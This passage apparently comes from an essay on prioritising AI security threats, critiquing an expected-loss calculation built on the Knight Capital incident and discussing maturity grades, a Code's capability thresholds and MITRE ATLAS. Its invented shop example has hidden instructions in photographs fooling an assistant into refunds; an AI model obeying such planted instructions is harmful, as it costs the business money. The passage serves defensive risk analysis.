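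Another objection is that a vivid incident can draw attention away from a worse threat or distort a careful calculation. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after a software update reactivated old code. Srivastava and Sah calculate expected loss as the chance of a failure, times the chance that it leads to harm, times the cost of that harm. Working backwards from the $440 million, they infer that each update had about a 98% chance of failing. But this treats the loss from one disastrous update as the expected loss, which is an average that includes all the uneventful updates.

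The same formula is more useful when a team applies it to every threat on the list. Suppose hidden instructions in photographs fool the shop's assistant ten times a year, a refund check stops eight of the attempts, and the other two cost £400 each. The expected loss is £800 a year. Suppose clerks also ask for 100 clean-ups a year, two go wrong, and staff notice one of them in time. If the other costs £3,000 in lost sales and apologies, faulty clean-ups are the duller threat but cost nearly four times as much. These numbers are invented, and the shop's own would be guesses, but estimating the same quantities for both threats helps the team judge the duller one fairly.

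The objection to maturity grades is more serious, because a busy manager can easily take "feasible" to mean that a threat can wait. A defender of the grades could make a good case for starting with attacks criminals already use, since a team has to start somewhere and this is better than relying on intuition. That case doesn't justify leaving out the other attacks.

How long developers can wait to address a threat should depend on how much harm the first incident would do. The Code has four fixed risks for which that harm could be enormous. For each one, it requires developers to define risk levels based on what a model can do, including at least one level the current model has not reached. They must also estimate when a future model will pass the highest level any of their models has reached so far. These duties apply even if no incidents have been recorded.

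A fixed list can become outdated too. The Code's drafters recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases. MITRE updates ATLAS every month.
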